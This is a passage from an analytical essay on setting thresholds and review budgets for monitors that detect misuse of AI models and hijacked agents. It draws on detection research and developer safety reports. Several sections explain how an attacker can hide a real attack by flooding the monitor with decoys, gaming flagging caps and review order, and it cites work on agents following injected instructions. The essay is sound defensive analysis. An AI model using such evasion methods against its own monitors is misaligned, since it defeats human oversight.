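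An engineer who trains a monitor on balanced data and flags every session it scores above 50% requires a likelihood ratio of only 1. With the two bell curves, that puts the threshold at 1.5 and flags 6.7% of harmless sessions. That threshold would be right if 1 session in 101 were an attack, but at 1 in 10,000 the operator should require a likelihood ratio 100 times as high.

The distortion is easy to reverse if the operator knows the real attack rate. Elkan shows how to convert a probability from one base rate to another. The operator expresses the detector's output as odds, divides by the odds of an attack in the training data, and multiplies by the odds in real traffic. Another method, Platt's scaling, fits a second model that converts the detector's outputs into realistic probabilities. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* describes uncorrected predictions as "severely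 biased". But either correction is only as accurate as the attack rate it relies on, and an attacker can change the real rate after the correction. Automatically re-estimating the rate helps only to the extent that the operator can trust the traffic used for the estimate.

Real card data show how the best training mix depends on the fraud rate. In *Distributed Data Mining in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Chan, Fan and colleagues (1999) used 500,000 Chase Bank transactions, 20% of them fraudulent. They scored detectors by cost, counting the transaction amount for each missed fraud and a fixed sum for each investigation. After many trials, they settled on training data that were half fraud. At $50 an investigation, a combination of detectors trained on that mix saved $761,000 in the test month, compared with $575,000 for one trained on the original mix.

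When the researchers halved fraud to 10% of the data, the best training mix fell from 50% fraud to 30%. The two results fit Elkan's theory fairly well. In both cases, the best mix multiplied the odds of fraud by about four, which is the right adjustment if a missed fraud costs about four times as much as a false alarm. With only two mixes to compare, this may be a coincidence. Still, a bank that kept training on half fraud after its fraud rate halved would have been using a mix suited to the old rate.

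When 1 transaction in 100 was fraudulent, the method no longer beat the bank's existing system, and at 1 in 1,000 neither system saved any money. Chan and colleagues concluded that when fraud is rare enough, looking for it costs more than it saves. They acknowledged that real fraud is much rarer than the 20% in their data, and suggested that the banks may have supplied mainly transactions that were hard to judge. The savings are therefore weak evidence of what a bank would gain across all its payments.

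For most purposes, Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and setting the threshold to reflect how harmful each kind of error is. He argues that changing the balance of classes in the training data has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. His approach is also practical when the attack rate may change, because retraining a detector can take much longer than changing a threshold.

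### Do the error rates stay the same?

All these failures come from assuming an attack rate, which an attacker can make wrong, so an operator might try to tune the detector without one. If an attacker sends more of the same attacks, the detection rate, the false-positive rate and the ROC curve all stay the same. The operator can therefore set a maximum false-positive rate and choose the threshold with the highest detection rate within that limit. This is the Neyman–Pearson criterion.

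The argument holds for the two error rates, but the threshold suits some attack rates much better than others. With the two bell curves, a maximum false-positive rate of 0.1% puts the threshold at 3.09, which minimizes expected loss only if about 1 session in 11,800 is an attack. An operator may still have good reasons to set such a limit, especially a shortage of reviewers.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors for AI agents that are following instructions planted by an attacker. In the eleven earlier evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One detector they tested had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With its threshold set to catch 80% of the attacks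 in its training data, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions were attacked.

Webb and Ting raised a more basic objection, that the error rates themselves may change. In *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance* (2005), they argued that a ROC curve cannot be expected to predict performance at a new base rate when a class contains subgroups that grow or shrink at different speeds, or when the features the detector uses are causes of the class.

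Their example of the second situation is a golfer who plays only on days when the weather is pleasant and they have no other commitments. Suppose each condition holds on half of all days, independently, and a detector predicts golf whenever the weather is pleasant. The detector catches every day of golf, but it also predicts golf on a third of the days without it, when the weather is pleasant but the golfer is busy. If the weather improves so that 80% of days are pleasant, the golfer plays more often, and the false-positive rate doubles to two thirds. Any change in the weather that raises the base rate of golf also raises the detector's false-positive rate.

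Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accepted this for golf but denied that it holds everywhere. In many problems the class causes the features. An infection causes fever and coughing, so an epidemic produces more patients with the same symptoms. Worn heating elements in a factory cause a particular defect in fluorescent tubes, so more tubes have that defect as the elements age. In such cases the base rate can change while each class looks the same as before. This is called prior shift, and the ROC curve stays valid under it.

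Attacks are mostly like the infections, since a break-in or a fraud causes the traces the monitor detects. But Fawcett and Flach conceded that subgroups can cause trouble here too, as in mobile phone fraud. Business users and teenagers use their phones differently, and there may be different kinds of fraudster as well. If one of these groups grows faster than the others, both error rates can change.

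This concession matters a great deal when attackers choose which kind of attack to add. In the running example, suppose that 90 of the 100 daily attacks are crude and the monitor catches 95% of them, while the other 10 are careful and it catches 45%. The overall detection rate is still 90%. Adding 900 crude attacks a day raises it to 94.5%, while adding 900 careful ones lowers it to 49.5%. The attack rate is 0.1% in both cases, but more than nine times as many attacks get through in the second case.

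One such surge came in April 2003, when spammers flooded inboxes with offers of playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men. Fawcett used the episode to show that the content of spam changes along with its volume. A filter trained in March would have received more spam, including words it hadn't learned to associate with spam.

Harmless traffic also has subgroups, and some are harder to tell from attacks than others. Abbasi and colleagues kept the attack rate at 2% and changed only the share of harmless sessions that were hard to distinguish. The share of alerts that came from real attacks ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. An attacker can add hard-to-distinguish sessions by sending decoys.

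Pure prior shift is realistic when an attacker runs the same script more often, or when many people start using the same published attack. It is more plausible over a few hours than over months, because attackers need time to learn which versions get through. It is less realistic when the score depends on volume, as in a system that counts payment attempts per card or per hour. Sending more attacks then makes each one look more suspicious, which helps the defender.

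A defender does best to treat prior shift as a lower bound on what an attacker can do. An attacker who can send more attacks can usually send more of the same kind. They will switch to another kind only if they expect it to work better, though they may be wrong.

### A threshold for every attack rate

An operator who cannot predict the attack rate could look for a threshold that limits the damage at any rate. With a fixed threshold and pure prior shift, the average cost per session is a straight line in p. It runs from FA, when no session is an attack, to (1 − D)M, when every session is. The worst case is whichever end is higher. Lowering the threshold raises the first end and lowers the second, so the worst case is as small as possible when the two are equal:

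FA = (1 − D)M

This is the minimax threshold. It gives the same expected loss at every attack rate, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the rate.

For the two bell curves, the minimax threshold is about 0.32, where the monitor catches 99.6% of attacks but flags 37% of harmless sessions. The total loss over a million sessions is about 373,000 at any attack rate. If 1 session in 10,000 is an attack, that is 59 times the loss at the best threshold for that rate. If 1 in 100 is, it is nearly three times the loss.

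The minimax threshold's losses are so high because it guards against attack rates that hardly any attacker could produce. It is the threshold an operator would choose if a quarter of all sessions were attacks. In the running example, reaching that rate would take about 340,000 attacks a day. If each attack needed a new account at 15 cents, the accounts would cost roughly $51,000 a day. The ordinary threshold of 3.04, left unchanged, results in lower losses than the minimax one until attacks exceed 0.7% of sessions, more than 70 times the rate it was set for.

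The minimax threshold's guarantee also covers only changes in the attack rate. If attackers switched to a version of the attack that scored 2 on average instead of 3, the threshold would miss 4.7% of their attacks instead of 0.4%.

A more practical approach is to decide which attack rates are plausible and prepare for those. Provost and Fawcett note that a range of rates and costs corresponds to a stretch of the ROC curve. If one detector is best along the whole stretch, the uncertainty hardly matters. If different detectors are best in different parts of it, the operator can keep them all and switch between them. Provost and Fawcett prove that this combination can match the best available detector under any conditions, but someone still has to tell the system what the conditions are or adjust it as results come in. If the attack rate jumps within an hour and reviewers take a day to confirm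 attacks, the system will switch too late.

If the operator has to choose one threshold in advance, knowing the range of possible attack rates still helps. Suppose the rate could be anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. A threshold of about 1.87 catches 87% of attacks and flags 3.1% of harmless sessions. At either end of the range, the loss per million sessions is about 26,000 higher than with the best threshold for that rate, and in between the excess is smaller. The excess would be 382,000 if the operator set the threshold for the low rate and the true rate was the high one, and about 62,000 in the reverse case. But the compromise still produces about 31,000 false alarms a day, roughly 26 times as many as the reviewers can open.

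## False-positive limits and review limits in AI misuse monitoring

An operator who wants to keep flags within reviewers' capacity can limit them in three ways, but these no longer give the same results when an attacker changes the attack rate.

A false-positive budget limits the share of harmless activity the monitor flags, while a flagging cap limits the share of all activity it flags, including attacks. Review capacity is the number of flags reviewers can examine in a given time. In the running example, a budget of 0.1% of harmless sessions, a cap of 0.12% of all sessions and a capacity of 1,200 flags a day allow almost the same number of flags on an ordinary day, so they are easy to treat as one limit.

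### Why the limits agree when attacks are rare

With p, D and F as before, the share of all activity that the monitor flags is

pD + (1 − p)F = F + p(D − F)

The first term on the right is the false-positive rate, and the second is what attacks add to it. In the running example, the sum is 0.109% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, so an operator who confused the two would be wrong by only 9%.

Pramod and colleagues set their budget on harmless conversations alone, because an operator can then hold the false-positive rate fixed however much misuse there is. Research on supervising untrusted AI agents also uses fixed audit budgets, which nominally limit everything flagged, harmful or not. Pramod and colleagues write in an appendix that the two kinds of limit coincide in deployment, where misuse is rare and most flags come from harmless activity.

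The share of sessions flagged is close to the false-positive rate only if attacks are rare compared with that rate. If a better monitor had a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the usual 100 attacks would produce 90 flags and the harmless sessions about 100. The flagged share would then be nearly twice the false-positive rate, even without a flood of attacks. The lower a monitor's false-positive rate, the fewer attacks it takes to make the false-positive limit and the review limit differ.

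### Adding 10,000 crude attacks

Suppose an attacker adds 10,000 crude attacks to the usual million sessions, and the monitor flags 90% of those attacks. Attacks then make up about 1% of all sessions. The table compares this day with an ordinary day and with a day when someone adds a million ordinary sessions instead.

| Limit | Ordinary day | 10,000 crude attacks added | 1,000,000 ordinary sessions added |
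|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive budget, 0.1% of harmless sessions | 1,090 flags | 10,090 flags | 2,090 flags |
| Flagging cap, 0.12% of all sessions | up to 1,200 flags | up to 1,212 flags | up to 2,400 flags |
| Review capacity | 1,200 reviews | 1,200 reviews | 1,200 reviews |

The monitor stays within its false-positive limit during the flood because it still flags the same 1,000 harmless sessions. But it now raises 10,090 flags in total, and reviewers can open only 1,200. If they pick flags at random, they open about 11 of the 90 that came from the original attacks, and the rest join a backlog.

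The flagging cap prevents a backlog because the threshold rises until only 1,212 sessions exceed it. If the crude attacks score higher than the original ones, they fill the cap and the monitor flags none of the original attacks. If all the attacks score alike, the monitor still flags about 12 of the original 100. Reviewers would see a queue of normal length in which nearly every flag was a real attack, and would have little reason to suspect that the monitor had stopped catching subtler ones.

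An attacker can fill the cap with about 1,200 attacks, far fewer than 10,000, if they reliably score above the attack the attacker wants to hide. At the earlier price of 15 cents per account, using a new account for each attack costs about $180 in total.

Many operators would use past scores to set a threshold that meets the cap, instead of adjusting it continuously. If they used the previous day's scores, the flood would first produce 10,090 flags, as it does under the false-positive budget. The threshold would then be far too high the next day, when the attacker could send only the subtle attacks. An operator can keep the flood from raising the threshold by setting it on a fixed sample of old traffic, which attackers can't add to. The cap then works like a false-positive budget, so the flood again produces extra flags.

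The flagging cap also fails in the opposite direction, by permitting too many flags. Adding a million bland sessions raises the cap to 2,400 flags. If the operator then lowers the threshold to use the whole allowance, reviewers get twice as many flags as they can open, even if none of the flags come from the bland sessions.

Of the three limits, only review capacity reflects how much work reviewers can do, but it doesn't determine which flags they open. An operator who always reviews the highest-scoring flags first gets the same result as with the flagging cap. Choosing flags at random at least gives each original attack that raised a flag a 12% chance of review.

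### When the model refuses the attack

The false-positive budget depends on what the operator counts as harmless, and refused attacks are hard to classify. If an AI model refuses all 10,000 crude requests, nobody gets harmful help. An operator looking for malicious users would still count the requests as attacks, but one looking for harmful actions might count them as harmless.

Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as false if the agent had refused at the first harmful step. They made copies of harmful conversations, changed so that the agent refuses instead of going along. Monitors meant to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies with most of the models tested.

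On that definition, a flood can also push the monitor over its false-positive budget. If the model refuses all the crude attacks and the monitor flags 9,000 of them, the operator records 10,000 false flags and a false-positive rate of almost 1%, ten times the budget. To get back within budget, the operator has to raise the threshold until only about 1,010 of these sessions exceed it, which can leave the subtle attacks below the threshold, just as the flagging cap does. Counting refused attacks separately from harmless sessions and successful attacks prevents this.

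### AI monitors at low attack rates

To stay within any of these limits, an operator needs a monitor that flags few harmless sessions. Published tests suggest that many AI monitors flag too many. Pramod and colleagues report detection at a false-positive rate of up to 10%. At that rate, one of their better monitors caught 94% of harmful tasks that a user had split into steps and 99.7% of attacks hidden in a tool's output. In the running example, a 10% false-positive rate would mean about 100,000 false flags a day.

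Some monitors could not meet even that budget. A monitor that scores conversations from 1 to 10 may give many harmless ones a 10, so any threshold that flags the top-scoring attacks also flags those conversations. For attacks hidden in tool output, one monitor that read the whole conversation could not get its false-positive rate below 63%.

Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect of rare attacks more directly. They trained simple detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic records of AI agents working on tasks such as email, banking and coding. They then measured the detectors' error rates on separate test records and calculated precision at attack rates from 1% to 10%.

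At a 2% attack rate, the detector described earlier, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, had a precision of 7.6%. It raised 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, of which about 15 were real attacks. At a 0.1% attack rate, its precision would be 0.4%. Another detector, which read the order of the agent's actions, had an area of 0.936. At the 2% rate, it raised 58 alerts per 1,000 sessions with a precision of 24%, three times that of the first detector, although their areas differed by only 0.057. The second detector caught 68% of attacks in the test, but its threshold was meant to catch 80%.

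The first detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harmless ones chosen to resemble attacks, so its precision depended heavily on the mix of the two. A false-positive budget therefore needs a description of the harmless sessions the operator used to measure it.

The same study reports results for AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model and the same instructions and decision rule, it flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions in AgentDojo, a collection of recorded agent runs, and 31% of those in AgentDrift. At a 2% attack rate, these results give a precision of 32% for AgentDojo and 5.4% for AgentDrift.

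New tools can also push a detector past its false-positive limit. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all tools from their first detector, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% at the same threshold. In a related test, they trained detectors on four kinds of work and tried them on a fifth, then reset the thresholds to restore the original rate of alerts, which in practice caps the number of flags. This roughly halved the first detector's false-positive rate, though 22% to 31% of harmless sessions still raised a flag. But after the reset, the detector that read the order of actions caught only 12% to 27% of attacks. Resetting the thresholds controlled the number of alerts but did not improve how well the scores separated attacks from harmless work.

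Two other benchmarks use attack rates near 8%. *PreAct-Bench* recalculates precision at that rate. The rate comes from studies of malicious queries to chatbots, so it only roughly approximates how often agents misbehave. *PreAct-Bench* calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of misconduct and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the seven models compared met both requirements.

An 8% rate is still very high compared with the running example. The model Qwen3-30B had a precision of 89% and missed 27% of misconduct. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.8%, so at 1 attack in 10,000 its precision would be about 1%. GPT-5.4 made no false flags and missed 31% of misconduct. But a test with about 500 ethical cases cannot rule out a false-positive rate of 0.6%, which would mean 6,000 false flags a day in the running example. Testing a monitor for use at low attack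 rates takes a very large number of harmless sessions.

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, built a test set of 7,935 coding-agent runs, 8.1% of which go wrong, and marked the step where each bad run goes wrong. A guardrail with 847 fixed rules caught 86% of the bad runs, but more than three quarters of its alerts came on harmless steps before the agent had done anything wrong. When results are counted by run, such an alert is a success because the run later goes wrong. But a reviewer who opened the alert at the time would find only ordinary code and would probably dismiss the alert.

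### Why longer sessions raise more false alarms

An agent can work for hours in a single session, and most monitors flag the session if any part of it crosses the threshold. Longer sessions therefore raise an honest user's chance of being flagged, just as repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If each harmless step has an independent 0.1% chance of raising a flag, the chance of a false alarm is 4.9% for a 50-step session and 18% for a 200-step session. The actual chance grows more slowly because steps are not independent, and a session that looks suspicious at one point is likely to look suspicious at others. But an operator who sets a false-positive budget per session can still exceed it when honest users start giving agents longer tasks.

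*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes Iris Cyber Probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of Reflection AI's language model, Beam, as it processes each token, or piece of text. The researchers trained the probe on more than a million labelled passages from agent sessions. Because one false flag can interrupt a whole session, they set the thresholds so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set.

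At that setting, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in new sessions and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. At a stricter setting of 1%, it flagged 0.98% of harmless sessions but detected only 65% of harmful passages. Session-level detection fell less, from 94% to 80%.

The false-positive rate also depended on where the sessions came from.

| Harmless sessions | Share flagged at the 5% setting |
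|---|---|
| Real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection | 0.56% |
| Synthetic sessions | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Sessions from the vendor Handshake | 9.6% |
| Sessions from the security company Gray Swan | 19.3% |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points. Still, in the running example, where reviewers can open 1,200 flags a day, the same thresholds would produce about 5,600 false flags a day if the example's sessions resembled the coding sessions, and about 69,000 if they resembled the deployment data.

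The coding sessions were up to 1.02 million tokens long. Alfano and colleagues note that long sessions create more opportunities for false alerts, and above 128,000 tokens their probe flagged fewer sessions than two alternative probes did. There is little evidence on how quickly false alerts increase with session length, because a rate of 0.56% among 3,217 sessions means about 18 flagged sessions, spread over six groups by length, and the group of longest sessions contained only 339. Language models that classified whole sessions raised fewer false alarms, with two flagging at most 0.1% and one flagging none, but they worked on finished sessions and could not have interrupted an attack in progress.

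### The rates that developers publish

AI developers have begun to publish how often their misuse classifiers act on real traffic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several such figures. Most are shares of all activity and include the attacks that the classifiers caught, so they are not false-positive rates, though they are easy to misread that way.

The lowest rate comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes classifiers meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The final system flagged 0.05% of traffic in shadow deployment, where it scored live traffic without affecting users' answers. An earlier version had refused 0.38%.

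When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

| Safeguard | Published rate | Share of | What a flag does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Constitutional Classifiers | 0.38% | All production traffic | Refuses the request |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.05% | All production traffic | Nothing in the trial, refusal in normal use |
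| Claude Fable 5 at launch | Under 5% | All sessions | Sends the request to a weaker model |
| Iris Cyber Probe | 0.56% | Harmless coding sessions | Nothing, since the sessions were recordings |

Only the last rate is a share of harmless activity alone, and it comes from a test collection. When attacks are rare, the flagged share of all traffic still sets an approximate upper limit on the false-positive rate. If the classifier flags 0.05% of all traffic, it cannot be flagging much more than 0.05% of harmless traffic. But the flagged share can change even when the classifier does not. In the running example, the flood raises it from 0.11% to 1.0% while the false-positive rate stays at 0.1%.

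The 0.05% and 5% figures are also closer than they look. If a classifier flags each exchange independently with a probability of 0.05%, about 4.9% of 100-exchange sessions will have at least one flag. The two systems cover different subjects, so the figures cannot show which classifier is better.

Later announcements mostly give changes instead of rates. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 describes fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of another model, Opus 5.

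On the software company Waxell's blog, Kelly quotes Anthropic as promising users of its coding tool "around 60% fewer interventions per session" from the new cybersecurity safeguards. The post describes this as 60% fewer false positives. The two figures would match only if nearly all the interventions had been mistakes, or if correct and mistaken interventions fell by the same proportion. Interventions also fall when attackers leave or when the classifier misses more attackers. To separate these explanations, a developer has to review a random sample of flags and publish how many were correct.

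### Blocking instead of flagging

If a classifier blocks requests automatically, no reviewer has to open the flags, so a flood of attacks can't overwhelm review capacity. In the running example, the monitor blocks 10,090 sessions during the flood of crude attacks, and no queue forms. It still catches 90 of the original 100 attacks, and it blocks about 1,000 harmless sessions, the same number as on an ordinary day.

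Automatic systems also have limited capacity, but a flood uses up much less of it. Cunningham and colleagues tested a two-stage design. The first classifier uses little compute and reads all traffic, then passes about 10% of it to a second classifier that uses about three times as much compute. The first stage doesn't block anything, so the design can tolerate many false alarms from it. By January 2026, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed two-stage systems that begin with a low-compute probe, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026).

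With these costs, adding 10,000 attacks to a million sessions raises the computing bill by about 3%, even if the first stage forwards every attack to the next stage. The same attacks give human reviewers more than nine times as many flags.

Blocking shifts the burden of false alarms to users. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic explains that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

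Elkan's rule sets a lower threshold for blocking when false alarms do less harm. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, so many users still get a useful answer. If passing on a harmless request does a tenth of the harm of refusing it, and missing an attack does 100 times the harm of that refusal, the operator should block when the probability of attack reaches about 0.1%, rather than about 1%.

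The harm is very unevenly spread, however. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the safeguards blocked almost all biology queries but triggered in under 5% of sessions overall. A biologist could therefore lose access to the model for nearly all professional work without much effect on the overall rate. Even after the August update, Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A budget for each group of users would reveal this problem, but the developer would have to know each user's group.

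Blocking also lets attackers learn at once that an attempt has failed and change it, whereas a silent flag reveals nothing until someone acts on it. In tests of the two-stage design, people hired to attack it found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries, or about one per 114,000. A search that long is practical only if a blocked request has very little consequence for the attacker. Closing accounts after repeated blocks would make the search harder, but it would bring back the problem of harmless users who often trigger the classifier.

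Alfano and colleagues found a similar gap between the success rates of the average attack and the persistent attacker. They replayed recorded attacks on Beam and counted those that succeeded without raising a flag by the end of the model's response. The probe reduced these from 8.27% of all attempts to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, though, at least one successful attack still raised no flag. The attacking system received no feedback from the probe, so an attacker who could see which attempts it blocked might do better.

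Letting users appeal blocks brings back the review queue, because attackers can appeal too. If everyone behind the 9,090 blocked attacks appealed, the operator would face roughly as much review work as before, only later. Charging for appeals or limiting them to established accounts would reduce that work, but would also make it harder for new users to get mistaken blocks reversed.

Anthropic combines its classifiers with other safeguards, including access controls and offline monitoring, which examines activity afterward. An operator can also use scores to block the clearest attacks automatically and send only doubtful sessions to reviewers. If the 9,000 crude attacks that the monitor catches all score above the blocking threshold, reviewers are left with at most 1,090 flags, which is within their capacity. To keep reviewers busy, an attacker would then have to send sessions that look suspicious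 enough to flag but not to block.

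## Floods of decoys and the backlog they leave

A flood can leave a backlog that takes months to clear. In the running example, the flood of 10,000 crude attacks produces 10,090 flags in one day. Reviewers open 1,200 of them, which leaves 8,890. On an ordinary day the monitor raises 1,090 flags, so the reviewers have time for only 110 old ones. At that pace they need about 81 days to clear the backlog.

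The recovery time after a flood is

days to recover = flags left over / (review capacity − flags on an ordinary day)

Because the spare capacity is so small, modest changes in staffing greatly change the recovery time. Reviewers who could open 1,500 flags a day would recover from the same flood in 21 days, while reviewers who could open 1,100 would need almost two and a half years. An operator who employs just enough people for the expected flags saves money on ordinary days but can barely recover from a flood.

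An attacker can also stop the backlog from shrinking by sending about 122 crude attacks a day. The monitor flags 90% of them, which uses up the 110 spare reviews. At 15 cents per account, the first flood costs $1,500, and keeping the backlog full costs about $18 a day.

### Which flags to open first

How much the backlog helps an attacker depends on the order in which reviewers open flags. If they open the oldest first, they eventually reach every flag, but a flag from the day after the flood waits about 7.4 days, and the wait shrinks only gradually over the 81 days. The monitor flags about 7,300 real attacks in that time, and those flags wait 3.7 days on average. That delay may be acceptable when the attacker is an employee who pads expenses for years, but it is far too long when the attacker can empty a bank account in an hour.

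If reviewers open the newest flags first, the flood delays only the flags raised that day. From the next morning, they can open all 1,090 new flags on the day they arrive and spend the spare time on old ones. An attacker who knows this will attack first and send the decoys afterwards, so that reviewers open the decoys before the flag for the real attack.

Reviewing the highest-scoring flags first works well if the decoys score lower than the attack they are meant to hide. If the decoys score higher than everything else, reviewers spend seven and a half days on decoys alone. Flags just above the threshold can wait the full 81 days, because new flags with higher scores keep arriving.

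| Order of review | Original attacks reviewed on the flood day, out of 90 flagged | A flag from the next day | What the attacker has to arrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | As few as 0 | Waits about a week | Decoys arrive before the attack |
| Newest first | As few as 0 | Gets a review the same day | Decoys arrive after the attack |
| Highest score first | As few as 0 | Waits about a week or longer | Decoys score higher than the attack |
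| Random | About 11 on average | Has a 12% chance of review that day | Only enough decoys |

Reviewing flags in random order protects no flag very well, but an attacker can't weaken that protection through timing or disguise. Reviewers reach about half of the flags from the day of the flood within six days, and about one in ten is still waiting after 16 days. As a compromise, an operator can give high-scoring flags better odds of review, and game theory can help set those odds.

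Another option is to delete the backlog. This would prevent delays for later flags, but with random review it would also discard about 79 of the 90 original attacks that the monitor flagged on the flood day. Reviewing the newest flags first protects later flags equally well without deleting anything.

### Alert flooding in 2001 and the throttles proposed in reply

Flooding a monitor with false alarms is an old idea in network security. Tedesco and Aickelin (2008), in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, recall a "media furore" in March 2001, when the FBI warned about an unreleased program called Stick. Stick and a similar tool, Snot, read the signatures of Snort, a free intrusion detector, and generated traffic to match them. Snort's signatures were public, so anyone could find out what traffic would trigger an alert.

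An alert flood can fill the detector's storage, or exceed the rate at which the detector can send alerts, so that some are lost. It can also produce more alerts than the analyst can review. Snort's developers responded by making the program ignore traffic that did not belong to an established connection. This made a flood harder to produce, because the attacker had to find a machine on the network that would answer. But some real attacks fit into a single packet, so the detector could not ignore all traffic outside established connections.

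Tedesco and Aickelin (2013), in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, doubted that hiring more analysts would help with a flood of alerts. Storage and processing power can grow to match the flood, but analysts' capacity grows at best in proportion to their number. On complicated work that needs coordination, adding people can even slow the team down. The paper proposed reducing the number of alerts with a token bucket filter, which network engineers already used to limit traffic.

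The filter adds tokens to a "bucket" at a fixed rate until the bucket is full. Each alert that passes through uses one token, and the filter blocks alerts that arrive when the bucket is empty. Tokens build up in quiet periods, so the filter can pass every alert in a short burst but only some of the alerts in a long flood.

In a test on a recording of a real flood, with 587,482 packets in 80 seconds, the detector raised 300,299 alerts without the token-bucket filter. With the filter set to hold ten tokens and add one per second, it raised 109.

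However, the filter let through only about one alert in 2,750. If a real attack had triggered another alert of the same kind during the flood, the filter would almost certainly have dropped it. According to the 2008 paper, plain throttling can discard important alerts and even help an attacker hide.

One fix is to count the surplus alerts instead of dropping them. The analyst then sees a single alert with the number of repeats, and can open the full list if necessary. With the time of each alert included, the log from the recorded flood would take about 755 kilobytes instead of 472,000. This works for floods of identical alerts, but a real alert of the same type would still look like another repeat.

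The other repair gives each step of a possible attack its own bucket, so thousands of alerts about one step can't crowd out a single alert about another. It relies on an attack graph, a map of the weaknesses an intruder could exploit in a network and what each would lead to. In a second test, this cut 300,741 alerts to 696. But the graph has to be complete, and an attacker can still flood the step they are about to take. Both tests measured only how the filters changed the detector's output and running time. Neither included a real attack hidden in the flood, so they don't show whether its alerts would get through.

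A throttle on each type of flag would prevent a backlog in the running example if all the crude attacks were alike. With a limit of 100 flags per type per day, reviewers would get 100 of the 9,000 extra flags plus the usual 1,090, for a total of 1,190. But an attacker who spread the same flood evenly over 90 types would get every flag through. The throttle therefore helps most where new variants are hard to produce.

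### A simulated attack on attention

Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, call this kind of flood an informational denial-of-service attack. It overwhelms a person with alerts, much as an ordinary denial-of-service attack overwhelms a computer with traffic. In their model of an industrial plant's control room, an attacker who has already broken in mixes real attacks with decoys, which they call feints, so that the operator fails to deal with the alerts that matter.

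In the model, the type and target of each attack depend only on those of the previous attack, and the gaps between attacks are random. Every attack produces an alert with a label, such as how critical it is. The label only partly indicates whether the attack is real. Neither the operator nor the designer of the defence knows the probabilities that govern the attacks.

The simulated operator has limited attention, which depends on expertise, stress and efficiency. Huang and Zhu borrow two ideas from psychology. The Yerkes–Dodson law holds that people perform best under moderate stress, and the sunk cost fallacy is the habit of continuing with something because of the effort already spent on it. They mainly measure the probability that the operator fails to finish responding to an alert.

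One defence makes some alerts less noticeable, depending on their labels, so that the operator has time to finish inspecting others. It learns which alerts to play down by trial and error, using the results of earlier inspections. The operator opens fewer alerts in exchange for dealing with them properly.

The defence reduced the risk from these attacks by up to 20% compared with the default of treating all alerts alike. Huang and Zhu simulated both the attacks and the inspections, so the result depends on how well their formulas describe tired people in a real control room.

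They also found an "attacker's dilemma", in which the attacker can't afford the most destructive floods. How often that applies outside the model depends on the price of a decoy. Ten thousand decoys cost $1,500 if each needs only a phone-verified account, but $2 million if each needs a fake identity document. In a plant, each feint could also help the defenders find out how the attacker got in.

### Does a flood give the attacker away?

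An attacker who uses a flood of decoys to hide an attack also alerts the operator. An operator who sees 10,090 flags instead of 1,090 can call in more reviewers, stop new sign-ups or delay payments until the queue is under control.

But the warning doesn't identify the flag that matters, so reviewers who pick flags at random still have only a 12% chance of opening it that day.

The operator learns more when the decoys share a feature that the hidden attack lacks. Suppose all the decoys come from accounts opened that morning, and the hidden attack from an older one. Reviewers can set aside the flags from new accounts and read the remaining 1,090 as on any other day. An attacker can prevent this by using a new account for the hidden attack too. Reviewers would then set it aside with the decoys, and a sample of 100 from those 9,000 flags would include it only about 1% of the time.

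Blocking the whole group would stop the hidden attack without anyone having to find it. This defense works best where the operator can block a large group quickly and undo mistakes later, as with accounts that are a few hours old. It works much less well where the decoys come from established customers, or where the monitor does not block actions and the damage is immediate. The attacker may also send floods that hide no attack, and an operator who shuts down sign-ups each time helps the attacker disrupt the service.

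### The flood of vulnerability reports

The best public figures on overloaded reviewers come from software security, where outsiders report vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). Someone has to check whether each report describes a real problem, just as a reviewer has to check each flag from a monitor. Many software makers run bug bounties, which pay for valid reports. Since 2025, AI has made reports much easier to write and real flaws much easier to find.

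Most of the senders act independently. They want money or credit, or to help, and many happen to run similar tools on the same code. No single person controls the rate. The figures show what overload does to a review team, but they can't show how well a deliberate flood would work, because nobody is choosing the timing or hiding one important report among the rest.

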